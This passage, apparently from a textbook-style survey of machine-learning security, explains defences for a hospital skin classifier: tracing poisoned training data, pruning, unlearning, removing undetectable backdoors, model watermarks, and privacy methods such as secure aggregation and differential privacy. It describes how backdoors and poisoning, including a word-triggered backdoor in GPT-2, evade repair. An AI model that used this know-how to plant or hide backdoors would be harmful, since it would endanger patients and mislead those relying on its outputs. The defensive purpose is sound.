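Containment can prevent much of the damage, but it can also disrupt service for honest users. Switching the classifier off as soon as somebody notices the fraud would stop the count at 200, but it would leave about 200,000 queries, nearly all of them honest, unanswered during the two days of repair. The hospitals could avoid this by running an earlier version, if they had kept one and knew that it predated the poisoning.

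The estimate assumes that the attack rate is constant and that the repair works. It also treats every successful attack as equally harmful, although missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole to collect insurance money.

### Tracing poisoned records

Tracing starts from a single mistake, such as a classifier labelling a photograph of a harmless mole with a blue dot as melanoma. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that traces such a mistake back to the training records that caused it.

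Tracing an attack to the poisoned records is difficult because every training record influences the model's parameters a little, and poisoned records work as a group. Removing one poisoned record changes almost nothing, and there are too many possible groups to try them all. Influence functions, an older technique, use calculus to estimate how much each record contributed to an answer. When Shan and colleagues tried them on a simple CIFAR-10 backdoor, precision (the share of flagged records that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned records that were flagged) were both below 69 percent. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

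Their own tool groups the training records by their effect on the parameters, then removes one group's influence from the model with a fast form of unlearning. If the model is still just as likely to make the mistake, the tool rules that group out as the cause. It regroups the remaining records and repeats the process until only those responsible for the mistake are left.

Across six kinds of poisoning attack, on images and on malware, precision was above 98.4 percent and recall above 96.8 percent. With 1,000 poisoned photographs, those rates would mean finding 968 and wrongly flagging about 16 clean ones. If the hospitals have logged who supplied each photograph, and 968 of those flagged came from one hospital and a few from the others, there would be little doubt about who was responsible. Precision matters more here than in ordinary screening because the result may be used to accuse someone.

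Shan and colleagues also adapted four existing defences to the same task, including the spectral signatures used for screening. Some coped with simple attacks, but all failed against stronger ones. The tool withstood several attacks that its own developers designed to evade it, but many detectors looked just as good until outsiders tried to break them.

The tool needs the photograph that the model got wrong, the model, and all the training data. In the hospitals' federated system the server never sees the training data, so the tool would have to look for malicious participants instead of poisoned photographs. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, propose what they call the first method for this. Their experiments also confirm that defences during federated training often do poorly when participants hold very different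 kinds of data or when many of them are malicious, which is a reason to have a reactive defence ready as well.

An evasion attack leaves nothing in the training data to trace. The best response is usually to retrain the model on the altered photographs.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

A defender who cannot find the poisoned records may still be able to weaken the backdoor. Pruning is based on the idea that a backdoor depends partly on units of the network that ordinary inputs hardly activate. The defender runs clean photographs through the model and removes the units that stay mostly inactive. Fine-tuning then trains the pruned model a little more on clean photographs, which restores lost accuracy and may overwrite what remains of the backdoor. Fine-tuning alone can leave the backdoor in place, because training on clean photographs does little to change the units that those photographs don't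 activate.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) combined pruning with fine-tuning, which eliminated most of the backdoors designed to produce one particular wrong answer. It was less effective against a traffic-sign backdoor designed to produce any wrong answer, where it cut the attack's success rate from 99 to 29 percent. When the attacker anticipated pruning and moved the backdoor into units that clean inputs also use, the rate fell from 90 to 37 percent.

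A partial repair is worth making while the hospitals retrain the model. At 29 percent, the fraudsters' 40 successes a day would fall to about 12. Suppose pruning takes half a day and full retraining takes two days. Counting from the moment the hospitals notice the attack, retraining alone would allow 80 more false diagnoses. Pruning alone would allow 20 in the first half-day and 12 a day after that, so its total would pass 80 after five and a half days. Starting both at once would allow only about 38.

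### Unlearning poison that the defender has found

If the hospitals know which photographs are poisoned, they can retrain the model from scratch without them, but this is slow and expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is meant to reach nearly the same result by adjusting the existing model.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each the complete list of poisoned records and up to a tenth of the computation of the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and an early language model, GPT-2, trained to judge film reviews. The attacks included targeted poisoning, a backdoor triggered by a word, and indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy.

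None of the methods matched retraining across the attacks, and some fell much further short than others. The figures below are for an indiscriminate attack that poisoned 1,250 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before any repair | 69.62% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.24% |
| Trained further on the remaining clean images | 86.69% |
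| SCRUB, which moves the model away from its old answers on the poison | 84.15% |
| Last layers trained further on clean images | 63.80% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the poison | 10% |

Further training on clean images repaired most of the damage, so the paper's title is too strong for this attack. But three of the methods left the classifier less accurate than the poison had, and gradient ascent reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing among ten classes.

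The ranking also changed with the attack. Further training on clean images typically failed against targeted poisoning, although accuracy stayed high. Gradient ascent, the worst method in the table, reduced the effect of targeted poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. The hospitals therefore could not choose a method by its record on a different attack. *MUBox* (2025), a later comparison, also gave each method all the poisoned data, already identified, and found that success varied a lot with the type and setting of the attack. One method handled 2,500 mislabelled images but lost accuracy with 5,000.

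Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poison is hard to unlearn. Poisoned records move the parameters further than the same number of clean records do, so a method with limited compute may not fully reverse the shift. They also seem to move the parameters in directions that clean records hardly affect, in which case more training on clean records cannot undo the shift. The evidence for both reasons comes from simple linear models, which have a single best solution to compare with, so it may not fully apply to deep networks.

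The fifth step of the response, checking the repair, turns out to be harder than it looks. Researchers commonly run a membership test on the deleted records and conclude that the model has forgotten them if the test cannot tell that they were ever in the training data. Most of the eight methods did well on such a test. Pawelczyk and colleagues then tried a more sensitive check. Before training, they added random noise ξ to some of the images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they computed for each image

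I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the clean image's pixels and ε is the strength of the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, g and ξ are unrelated and the values of I average zero. If training absorbed some of the noise, the average is above zero. No method brought this measure all the way to the level of a model that had never seen the noise.

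The hospitals might accept a model that fails this check, because a trace of harmless noise is not a working backdoor. They would still have to test the blue dot, which requires knowing what the trigger looks like.

Attackers can also target the repair process. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a slow-down attack by Marchant and colleagues, who poison records so that unlearning them produces a large approximation error. The system then exceeds its error limit and has to retrain in full. In the harm estimate, this increases the days to repair rather than the number of successes.

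### Unlearning when only some of the poison is known

The hospitals are unlikely to have a complete list of the poisoned photographs. More often, they will have inspected a sample of their data and found some, with an unknown number still in the rest. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*.

Retraining without a patient's photograph is the ideal response when she asks for its deletion, but it is a poor repair for poisoning if some of the poison is still in the data, because the model learns the backdoor again. Goel and colleagues put a simple trigger into 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1 percent of the training set. Retraining did not weaken the backdoor until they had identified at least 80 percent of the poisoned images, so roughly 100 leftover images were enough to preserve it.

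Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the parameters that matter disproportionately more for the known poison than for everything else, did much better. It removed the backdoor when only 10 percent of the poison (50 images) had been identified. However, it lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by an average of 8.9 percentage points. It also failed completely against a different manipulation, in which Goel and colleagues swapped half the labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs.

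They offer a plausible explanation. A backdoor ties one visual feature to one wrong label, and a few parameters can account for most of that link. In their measurements, some parameters mattered about 800 times as much for the poison as for the other data. Swapped labels spread their effect over the whole network, and no parameter mattered even 200 times as much for the poison, so there was no small group of parameters to shrink. The dishonest hospital could therefore make its attack harder to repair by flipping labels throughout its data, but testing would be more likely to expose it.

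The experiment closest to the skin classifier used scans of lymph-node tissue with two labels, cancer or no cancer. Selective dampening again removed a backdoor when little of the poison was known. SCRUB, which had done badly with ten classes, also did well here, because when there are only two labels, training a model away from the wrong one leads it to predict the right one. SCRUB might therefore also work on a classifier that only separates melanoma from harmless moles.

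Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, later modified selective dampening to cope better with outliers and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percent. However, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when developers have identified less than 80 percent of the manipulated data, though the results of selective dampening on simple backdoors are an exception.

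The 80 percent figure makes good tracing more valuable. A tool that finds 96.8 percent of 500 poisoned images misses 16, and with so few left, retraining would probably remove a simple backdoor. Goel and colleagues assumed that the known poison was a representative sample and contained no clean images. They did not test attackers who plan for unlearning.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

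All these repairs start from some evidence of an attack. Researchers have proved, however, that a contractor can plant a cryptographically undetectable backdoor, so an inspector would find no evidence of it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove such a backdoor without learning whether the model had one.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a calculator does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed number n as hours do on a clock, and it gets 15 percent of calculations wrong, scattered at random. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the calculator work out x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out u. All three operations are right at least 55 percent of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking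 the most frequent answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the calculator always gets x + y itself wrong.

To do the same with a machine-learning model, the defender needs to know something about the structure of the true function that the model has learned. Goldwasser and colleagues cover three classes of function.

Take linear functions of n inputs first. The defender wants the answer at a point x*, where the model might have a backdoor. The procedure draws two random points that lie on a straight line with x*, in such a way that each of them, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. If they lie at distances t₁ and t₂ from x* and the model's answers there are y₁ and y₂, extending the line back to x* gives

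y* = (t₂y₁ − t₁y₂) / (t₂ − t₁)

The defender repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median. The defender never queries the model on x*. To control the result, the contractor would have to corrupt the answers to a large share of ordinary inputs, which a simple accuracy test would reveal.

The weakness is that extending a line magnifies small errors. With distances of 0.8 and 1.0, an error of e in each answer can become an error of 9e at x*. When there are many inputs, most random points lie near the edge of the space, so t₁ and t₂ are almost equal and the magnification grows roughly in proportion to n, the number of inputs. In the basic version of the theorem, the model's usual error must be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will tolerate. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor would be about 3 million. A refined version reduces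 the growth from n to n^(9/10) if the noise in the true labels is not malicious.

The same approach works for polynomials of degree d, with d + 1 points on the line instead of two, but the magnification is far worse, on the order of (nd²)^d.

The defender can build an entire clean model for the remaining class, Fourier-heavy functions. The inputs are yes-or-no values, written as +1 and −1, and any function of them is a weighted sum of products of inputs. A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has size at least some τ. Shallow decision trees are an example. The average squared difference between two such functions equals the sum of the squared differences between their weights. So if the contractor's model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/2 of the true one, and every product with a nonzero true weight has a weight of size at least τ/2 in the model. A known algorithm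 finds those products by querying the model. The defender then estimates their weights from clean data and discards the contractor's model.

The removal procedure doesn't contradict the proof that undetectable backdoors exist, because it never tells a backdoored model from an honest one. It returns essentially the same result from either, so the defender can't learn from the result which one the contractor supplied. Removal also depends on the extra assumption that the true answers are close to one of these simple functions. The defender can check the model's accuracy, but generally has to take this assumption on trust.

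The diagnosis of skin photographs is not known to have any such structure, so the hospitals could not use the method today. *Backdoors in ML*, lecture notes by Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (April 2026), still lists as open questions what structure is needed to remove a backdoor and how well removal could work in practice. Randomised smoothing applies to any classifier but gives weaker protection. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a contractor can corrupt the answers for all the photographs close to a chosen one, so that smoothing, which averages over those answers, returns the corrupted answer.

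Such a procedure is reactive if the hospitals use it because they have begun to distrust the contractor, but preventive if they use it on every model they buy.

### Watermarks and fingerprints against model theft

Model theft calls for a different reaction, which is to gather evidence that a competing product came from the stolen model, because the owner's own copy needs no repair.

To watermark the classifier, the hospitals could take 100 meaningless patterns, label each "melanoma" or "harmless" by tossing a coin, and train the model to give those answers. If they later suspect a rival of copying the model, they can submit the patterns to the rival's product. An unrelated model would match about 50 of the labels by chance, and the probability of it matching 90 or more is less than one in 10¹⁵. The hospitals should leave a sealed copy of the patterns with a third party before launch, because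 otherwise the rival could produce patterns of its own and claim to be the victim.

This works best against someone who copies the model's file. A rival who trains a substitute on the classifier's predictions for ordinary skin photographs never submits the secret patterns, so the substitute may not learn them. This kind of watermark is technically a backdoor, so a rival who has the file can try to remove it with pruning and fine-tuning, which also weaken other backdoors. Adversarial training can erase it too.

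Fingerprinting does not require changing the model. The owner finds inputs on which the model already behaves unusually, such as photographs close to the boundary between its two diagnoses, and checks whether the suspect product gives the same outputs. The hospitals could do this even if they had not considered theft before launch. But models trained independently for the same task also share some mistakes, so the hospitals would have to show that the suspect agrees with their classifier much more often than unrelated models do.

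Both methods support a claim of ownership but don't stop the copying. The rival keeps selling its product until a court or a settlement ends the sales, so repair may take years rather than days. The evidence may also fail to persuade anyone if the rival blocks the test queries or had a licence to use the model.

### Can a reactive defender do as well as a proactive one?

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) argue in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that a defender who learns from attacks can do nearly as well as one who plans ahead, although security specialists often treat reactive defence as second best. They write about company networks, but their model is abstract enough to apply more widely.

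It represents a system as a network of steps that an attacker can take, some of which lead to rewards. The defender divides a budget B among the steps. Spending d(e) on a step e raises the attacker's cost of using it by d(e)/w(e), where w(e) measures how hard the step is to defend. In each round the defender allocates the budget, the attacker sees the allocation and chooses a route, and the defender then learns the route. The reactive defender starts with no knowledge and gradually moves money towards the steps that attackers have used, taking into account every past attack, not just the latest.

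The comparison is with the best fixed defence, chosen by somebody who knows the whole system in advance. After T attacks on a system with |E| possible steps, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds the profit against that ideal by at most

B√(log|E| / 2T) + B(log|E| + w̄)/T

where w̄ is the average of 1/w(e). With ten steps and every w(e) equal to 1, the gap is at most 14 percent of the budget after 100 attacks and about 1 percent after 10,000.

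A reactive defender can even do better than a planner who lacks that perfect knowledge. Suppose there are ten equally exposed targets and attackers care about only one. A planner who doesn't know which one it is spreads the budget evenly, so the real target gets a tenth of it. The reactive defender learns from the attacks which target to spend the money on.

The argument assumes that the defender can observe attacks, move the budget without loss, and survive any single attack. These assumptions are at least roughly true for the fraud against the skin classifier. Insurers eventually notice odd claims, staff can switch between problems, and doctors can re-examine most of the patients. But money already spent on a training run can't be recovered, so the budget is less flexible than assumed.

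For patient data, the first premise is doubtful because a membership test can consist of one ordinary-looking query, and the third fails because nothing can undo a leak. Barth and colleagues say that reactive defence is poorly suited to catastrophic attacks, because there is no next round in which to use the lesson. With ten steps and T = 1, their formula bounds the gap at more than four times the whole budget, so it guarantees nothing.

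The harm estimate also fails, because a leak continues to cause harm after the repair. Learning from the leak may protect patients whose photographs arrive later, but it does not help those already exposed.

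## Privacy-preserving defences, which limit what a system reveals

People use "privacy protection" for two different aims. The first is to hide data from whoever does the computing. While the hospitals train their classifier, the central server and the other hospitals should learn nothing about any one hospital's photographs. When a clinic later sends in a photograph for diagnosis, the operator of the computers should not be able to see it. The second aim is to limit what the finished model and its answers reveal, so that an employer who queries the classifier, or somebody who gets hold of its parameters, cannot work out whose photographs were in the training set.

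A measure can keep data secret during training without limiting what the trained model reveals, or vice versa. The hospitals could train in perfect secrecy and still release a model that has memorised some of their patients. They could also use a server where an administrator can read every photograph to train a model that reveals almost nothing about anyone.

### Why federated learning alone is not enough

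In federated learning the photographs never leave the hospital. The server does receive each hospital's update, though, and an update can contain a photograph in disguise. Suppose the first layer of the network computes z = Wx + b, where x holds the pixel values, W the weights and b a constant for each unit, called the bias. The gradients of the loss L are

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂z) xᵀ and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z

For each unit, the gradient for a weight is therefore the gradient for the bias multiplied by one pixel value. If the bias has a gradient of 0.02 and a weight has a gradient of 0.012, the pixel value is 0.012/0.02 = 0.6. The server can recover the whole photograph by repeating this division for each of the unit's weights.

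This method is exact only if the hospital computed the update from a single photograph and the network starts with this simple kind of layer. Real updates mix many photographs, so the server has to search for images that would have produced a similar update. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026), in *DisAgg*, name such attacks as the reason federated learning needs further protection. They also point out that the server can carry out these attacks while following the training procedure faithfully, by inspecting the updates it receives.

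### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates. In secure aggregation, every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, have updates of 5, 8 and 2, and do all arithmetic modulo 100, so numbers wrap around after 99. A and B share the mask 37, A and C share 81, and B and C share 64.

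- A sends 5 + 37 + 81 = 123, which wraps around to 23.
- B sends 8 − 37 + 64 = 35.
- C sends 2 − 81 − 64 = −143, which wraps around to 57.

The server adds 23, 35 and 57 to get 115, which wraps around to 15, the sum of the updates 5, 8 and 2. Any one of the three messages could have come from any update, because its masks are random. A real update is a list of millions of numbers, which the hospital rounds to whole numbers before masking. Each pair of hospitals generates its list of masks from one short shared key.

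If C loses its connection before sending anything, its masks stay in the sum and ruin it. The participants therefore give each other pieces of their keys in advance, so that those still connected can combine enough pieces to remove the leftover masks. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the best-known protocol, SecAgg, tolerates a third of the devices dropping out. It also stays secure if an attacker controls another third and sees everything that happens on the server.

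The extra traffic is modest. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) calculates that about a thousand users, each sending about a million values, would transmit 1.73 times as much data as without protection. The number of pairs is a bigger problem. Ten hospitals form only 45 pairs, but 100,000 phones form about five billion. Later protocols either pair each phone with only a few others or let it send a single message and leave the remaining work to a small committee of phones.

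Secure aggregation hides an individual update only within the sum of all the updates. If nine of the ten hospitals pool their updates, they can subtract them from the sum and read the tenth. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates to filter out poisoned ones. The finished model learns exactly what it would have learned without the masks.

### Computing on encrypted or divided data

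Homomorphic encryption lets somebody compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. A simple version hides a number m by adding a secret key k to it, with the same wrapping around as before. Adding two encrypted numbers gives

(m₁ + k₁) + (m₂ + k₂) = (m₁ + m₂) + (k₁ + k₂)

which is the sum of the messages, encrypted with the sum of the keys. Somebody who holds only k₁ + k₂ can decrypt the total but neither message. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describe a Google system that works on this principle, with much stronger encryption. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and small committees of phones hold the information needed to unlock the total.

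Stronger encryption takes much more arithmetic. In OPA, a one-message protocol of this type that Mehmood and colleagues use as their benchmark, each phone does roughly 2,048 multiplications per model parameter, or about 20 billion per round for a model with ten million parameters.

Fully homomorphic encryption can multiply encrypted numbers as well as add them, which is enough to run a whole classifier. A clinic could send an encrypted photograph, and the hospitals would return an encrypted diagnosis without seeing either. Multiplication takes much more computation than addition under encryption, so encrypted classification remains far slower than ordinary classification.

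Secure multi-party computation divides the work among several parties, none of whom sees the data. Suppose a hospital wants to hide the number 7. It draws a random line that passes through 7 at position 0, say f(t) = 7 + 5t, and gives three helpers the values at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two helpers can reconstruct the line and find the 7, but one helper can't, because a single value fits a line through any starting number. Real protocols use wrapped-around arithmetic here too, since otherwise the size of the value would be a clue. If several hospitals do this, each helper can add up the values it receives, and the totals lie on a line that starts at the sum of the secrets. Secure aggregation is a kind of multi-party computation, and it is relatively efficient because it needs only addition. The helpers have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers.

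Mehmood and colleagues' protocol, DisAgg, has a committee of phones add up the divided updates in this way. In their tests it was 4.6 times as fast as OPA for 100,000 phones and a model with 100,000 parameters. But with a million phones and a million parameters, each phone on the committee would have to download over 12 GB per round, against about 32 MB in OPA. A larger committee would reduce this to about 269 MB and still be three times as fast as OPA. Downloading that much every round might suit a hospital's server, but few people would want their phone to do it.

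Multi-party computation relies on the helpers being independent. If two of the three helpers in the example belong to the same company, that company can read the secret.

### Protected hardware

The fastest way to hide data from a computer's operator is to process it in a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that the operator cannot look into. The data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it only inside that area. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the program it is running, so a data owner such as a hospital can check the program before sending any data. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that gathers usage statistics this way.

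In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to training. Google had been training the language models in Gboard, its Android keyboard, by collecting updates from phones under secure aggregation. In the new system, phones send the training data itself, encrypted, with a policy listing the only programs allowed to process it. The policy goes into a public log, where outsiders can read the programs. A separate key server, which also runs on protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to a program on the list.

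Google's system trained an English keyboard model in three weeks, compared with two months under the old method, mainly because the servers no longer had to wait for phones to be idle and plugged in. So far Google has used the system only for models with up to ten million parameters. A hospital's rule against sharing photographs might also forbid sending them to somebody else's server, even when encrypted.

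Anyone who relies on protected hardware has to trust the chip. Attackers can sometimes infer data from side channels, such as how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses, and Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to find more of these. Their system therefore combines the hardware with encrypted addition, so individual data never appears unencrypted, even in protected memory.

The operator also still controls what goes in and out of the program. *DIST-FL* (2026) points out that in existing federated learning systems, this lets the operator manipulate inputs and outputs or roll the program back to an earlier state. Rollback is especially dangerous if the program protects its results with random noise. An operator who reran one step 100 times and averaged the results would cut the noise to a tenth. Daly and colleagues prevent this by having the key server record the last result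 released. If training publishes a result every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can restart from the saved state of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier.

Companies also use such hardware to protect what people send to a trained model. Daly and colleagues list services from Apple, Google and Meta that run language models this way. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) announced that Google's service would also store users' data between requests. Stored data is at greater risk than data that passes through once, because it may still be there when someone discovers a new flaw in the chip.

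### Differential privacy

None of these methods limits what the trained classifier reveals. Differential privacy does, and *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) gives the standard definition. Let M be a procedure that involves chance, such as a training run with added noise, and let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

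Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

Suppose S contains a certain patient's photograph and S′ does not. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including her photograph can make any result at most 10.5 percent more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. This limit also covers results such as a model that reveals her identity.

δ allows for rare exceptions and must be tiny. A procedure that published each photograph in full with probability 0.001 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. With 100,000 photographs, it would publish about a hundred. Developers therefore usually want δ well below one divided by the number of records.

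The guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows and however many queries the attacker sends. The same ε and δ cover anything computed from a private model, so the hospitals could answer 100,000 queries a day without weakening the guarantee. It covers only the training data, not the photographs that clinics submit for diagnosis.

Differential privacy does not hide the general facts a model learns. If a classifier has learned that an irregular border suggests melanoma, someone who has seen a patient's mole can draw conclusions about her whether or not her data was used in training. For the same reason, differential privacy does not stop a rival from copying what the model does.

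Any claim of differential privacy should specify the unit of protection, meaning what counts as one record. If the unit is a photograph and a patient has five in the data, the guarantee for that patient weakens from ε to 5ε. Making the patient the unit gives her the full ε guarantee but requires more noise.

### Differentially private gradient descent

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training in a few places:

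1. Choose a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of being in it.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ for each record separately.
3. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C, so that each record contributes gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). This is called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size B.
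5. Update the parameters with the result and add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

Clipping shrinks each photograph's gradient to length C if it is longer than that. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.5 stays as it is. Adding or removing one photograph then changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and noise in proportion to C can hide that change. Without clipping, a single strange photograph could produce a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it.

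The noise affects every parameter, so it harms large models more. For a model with d parameters, the noise in one update has a length of about σC√d/B. VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD, has about a billion parameters. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives σ as 0.614 and B as about 518,000, so the noise is about 4 percent as long as the longest gradient that one record may contribute. With the same σ and batches of 1,000, the noise would be about 19 times as long as that gradient. This helps to explain why Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement of the model, advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would use without differential privacy.

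The running total is called the privacy budget. Simply adding up the ε of each step gives a valid total, but a needlessly high one, because the noise in different steps partly cancels out what they reveal. A better method uses another measure of privacy cost, called zCDP and written ρ. Leaving aside the benefit of choosing batches at random, one step costs ρ = 1/(2σ²). These costs add up, and the total converts into

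ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

In 100 training steps with σ = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁶, each step has a privacy loss of ρ = 0.00125, which corresponds to an ε of 0.26. Adding the ε values gives a total of 26. Adding the ρ values first gives 0.125, which converts to an ε of 2.8, a far stronger guarantee for the same training. *LLM-CEG* (2026), which applies DP-SGD to language models trained on patient records, uses a related method to track privacy loss. Random batches reduce the privacy loss further, since a step reveals nothing about records outside its batch.

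### The bound on membership inference

Differential privacy limits membership inference directly. Suppose the employer has some test that takes the trained classifier and answers "patient" or "not a patient", and let O be the set of all classifiers for which the answer is "patient". If the person's photograph was in the training data, the test gives that answer with probability Pr[M(S) ∈ O], which is its true-positive rate (TPR). If the photograph was not there, the probability is Pr[M(S′) ∈ O], which is its false-positive rate (FPR). The definition then becomes

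TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

*That which we call private* (2019) states this bound and credits it to Hall and colleagues. The bound holds whether the test is the loss threshold described earlier or one that nobody has invented yet.

An employer who wants to act on the answer needs few false alarms. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) likewise describes the attacker's goal as a high true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, for example 0.1 percent. The table uses a false-positive rate of 1 percent and treats δ as zero. In its last column, the employer initially sees a 1 percent chance that somebody was a patient. A positive test can multiply those odds by at most e^ε.

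| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Highest probability the employer can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 35.5% |
| 8 | no useful limit | 96.8% |

At a false-positive rate of 1 percent and ε = 1, the test catches at most 2.7 percent of patients, hardly better than flagging 1 percent of people at random. The formula stops being informative once ε passes 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, because the limit it gives then exceeds 100 percent. At ε = 8, the limit is 2,981 percent. Swapping S and S′ in the definition gives another bound, but at ε = 8 it only rules out true-positive rates above 99.97 percent.

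### Why measured attacks do worse than the bound allows

In practice, membership tests often perform well below the bound set by ε, so a model with ε = 8 is not necessarily easy to attack.

The definition covers the most exposed record in the least favourable dataset, and most patients are less exposed than that. If a photograph's gradient has a length of 0.2 when the limit is 1, it moves the sum only a fifth as far as the calculation assumes. Its privacy loss ρ in that step is proportional to the square of the length, so it is a twenty-fifth of the assumed value. A photograph of an unusual melanoma may reach the limit repeatedly, so patients with the rarest conditions get the least extra protection.

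The calculation also usually assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update and knows all the other records, whereas the employer sees only the finished classifier's answers.

Finally, the attack may be weak. Detectors and robust classifiers have looked strong for the same reason, until somebody designed a better attack. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) examines a closely related bound for an attacker guessing whether a record was included, when both possibilities are equally likely. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, this attacker can be right at most 73 percent of the time. For many procedures no attacker can do that well, but for some an attacker can, so the bound cannot be lowered in general. If a developer tests an attack at ε = 8 and it performs poorly, a later attack may still do better.

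Measurements can disprove a privacy guarantee more conclusively than they can confirm one. If a test reaches a true-positive rate of 20 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, ε must be at least ln(20), or about 3, when δ is negligible. If those rates are measured reliably on a model advertised with ε = 1, the guarantee is faulty, perhaps because of a programming error in the clipping. JAX-Privacy, the software library whose components Google used to train VaultGemma, includes tools for such audits, according to Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*.

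### What private training costs in accuracy

VaultGemma is the best public example of how much differential privacy reduces a model's performance, because its developers applied it to all of the training. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The technical report compares it with GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019, and Gemma 3, a newer Google model of the same size as VaultGemma but without differential privacy. The scores below are percentages.

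| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. This slightly overstates VaultGemma's performance on HellaSwag, where it scores almost nine points below GPT-2. But part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 must come from differences other than privacy, since VaultGemma uses the design and training data of the older Gemma 2.

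The largest relative loss is in general knowledge, as one would expect from the guarantee. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can learn one that appears in many. The same applies to private information. If a person's address appears in ten sequences, the guarantee for the address is only ε = 20, which is no useful limit. According to the technical report, the training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately.

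Google also tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it continued with the next 50. Across about a million samples, it never did, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model sometimes did. Membership inference can succeed with much weaker evidence of leakage than a 50-token recitation, so this result does not rule it out.

No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared by September 2026. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still presented it as the example of private training at production scale. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) also used VaultGemma to study private training from scratch.

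Ramesh and colleagues found that private training can make a language model less accurate in ways that ordinary measures miss. They trained GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles newer than anything it had seen, and asked it to write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, the average share of correct claims was 37.7 percent without privacy, 33.8 percent with ε = 16 and 31.6 percent with ε = 8. The original model, which had seen none of the new articles, scored 32.9 percent, so training with ε = 8 did not measurably improve its accuracy on these topics. The private models made false claims where they hadn't learned the facts, rather than leaving them out. Yet they often did better on perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text. The differences in accuracy are small, and the one for ε = 16 was not statistically significant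 when averaged by topic, but human reviewers found the same tendency.

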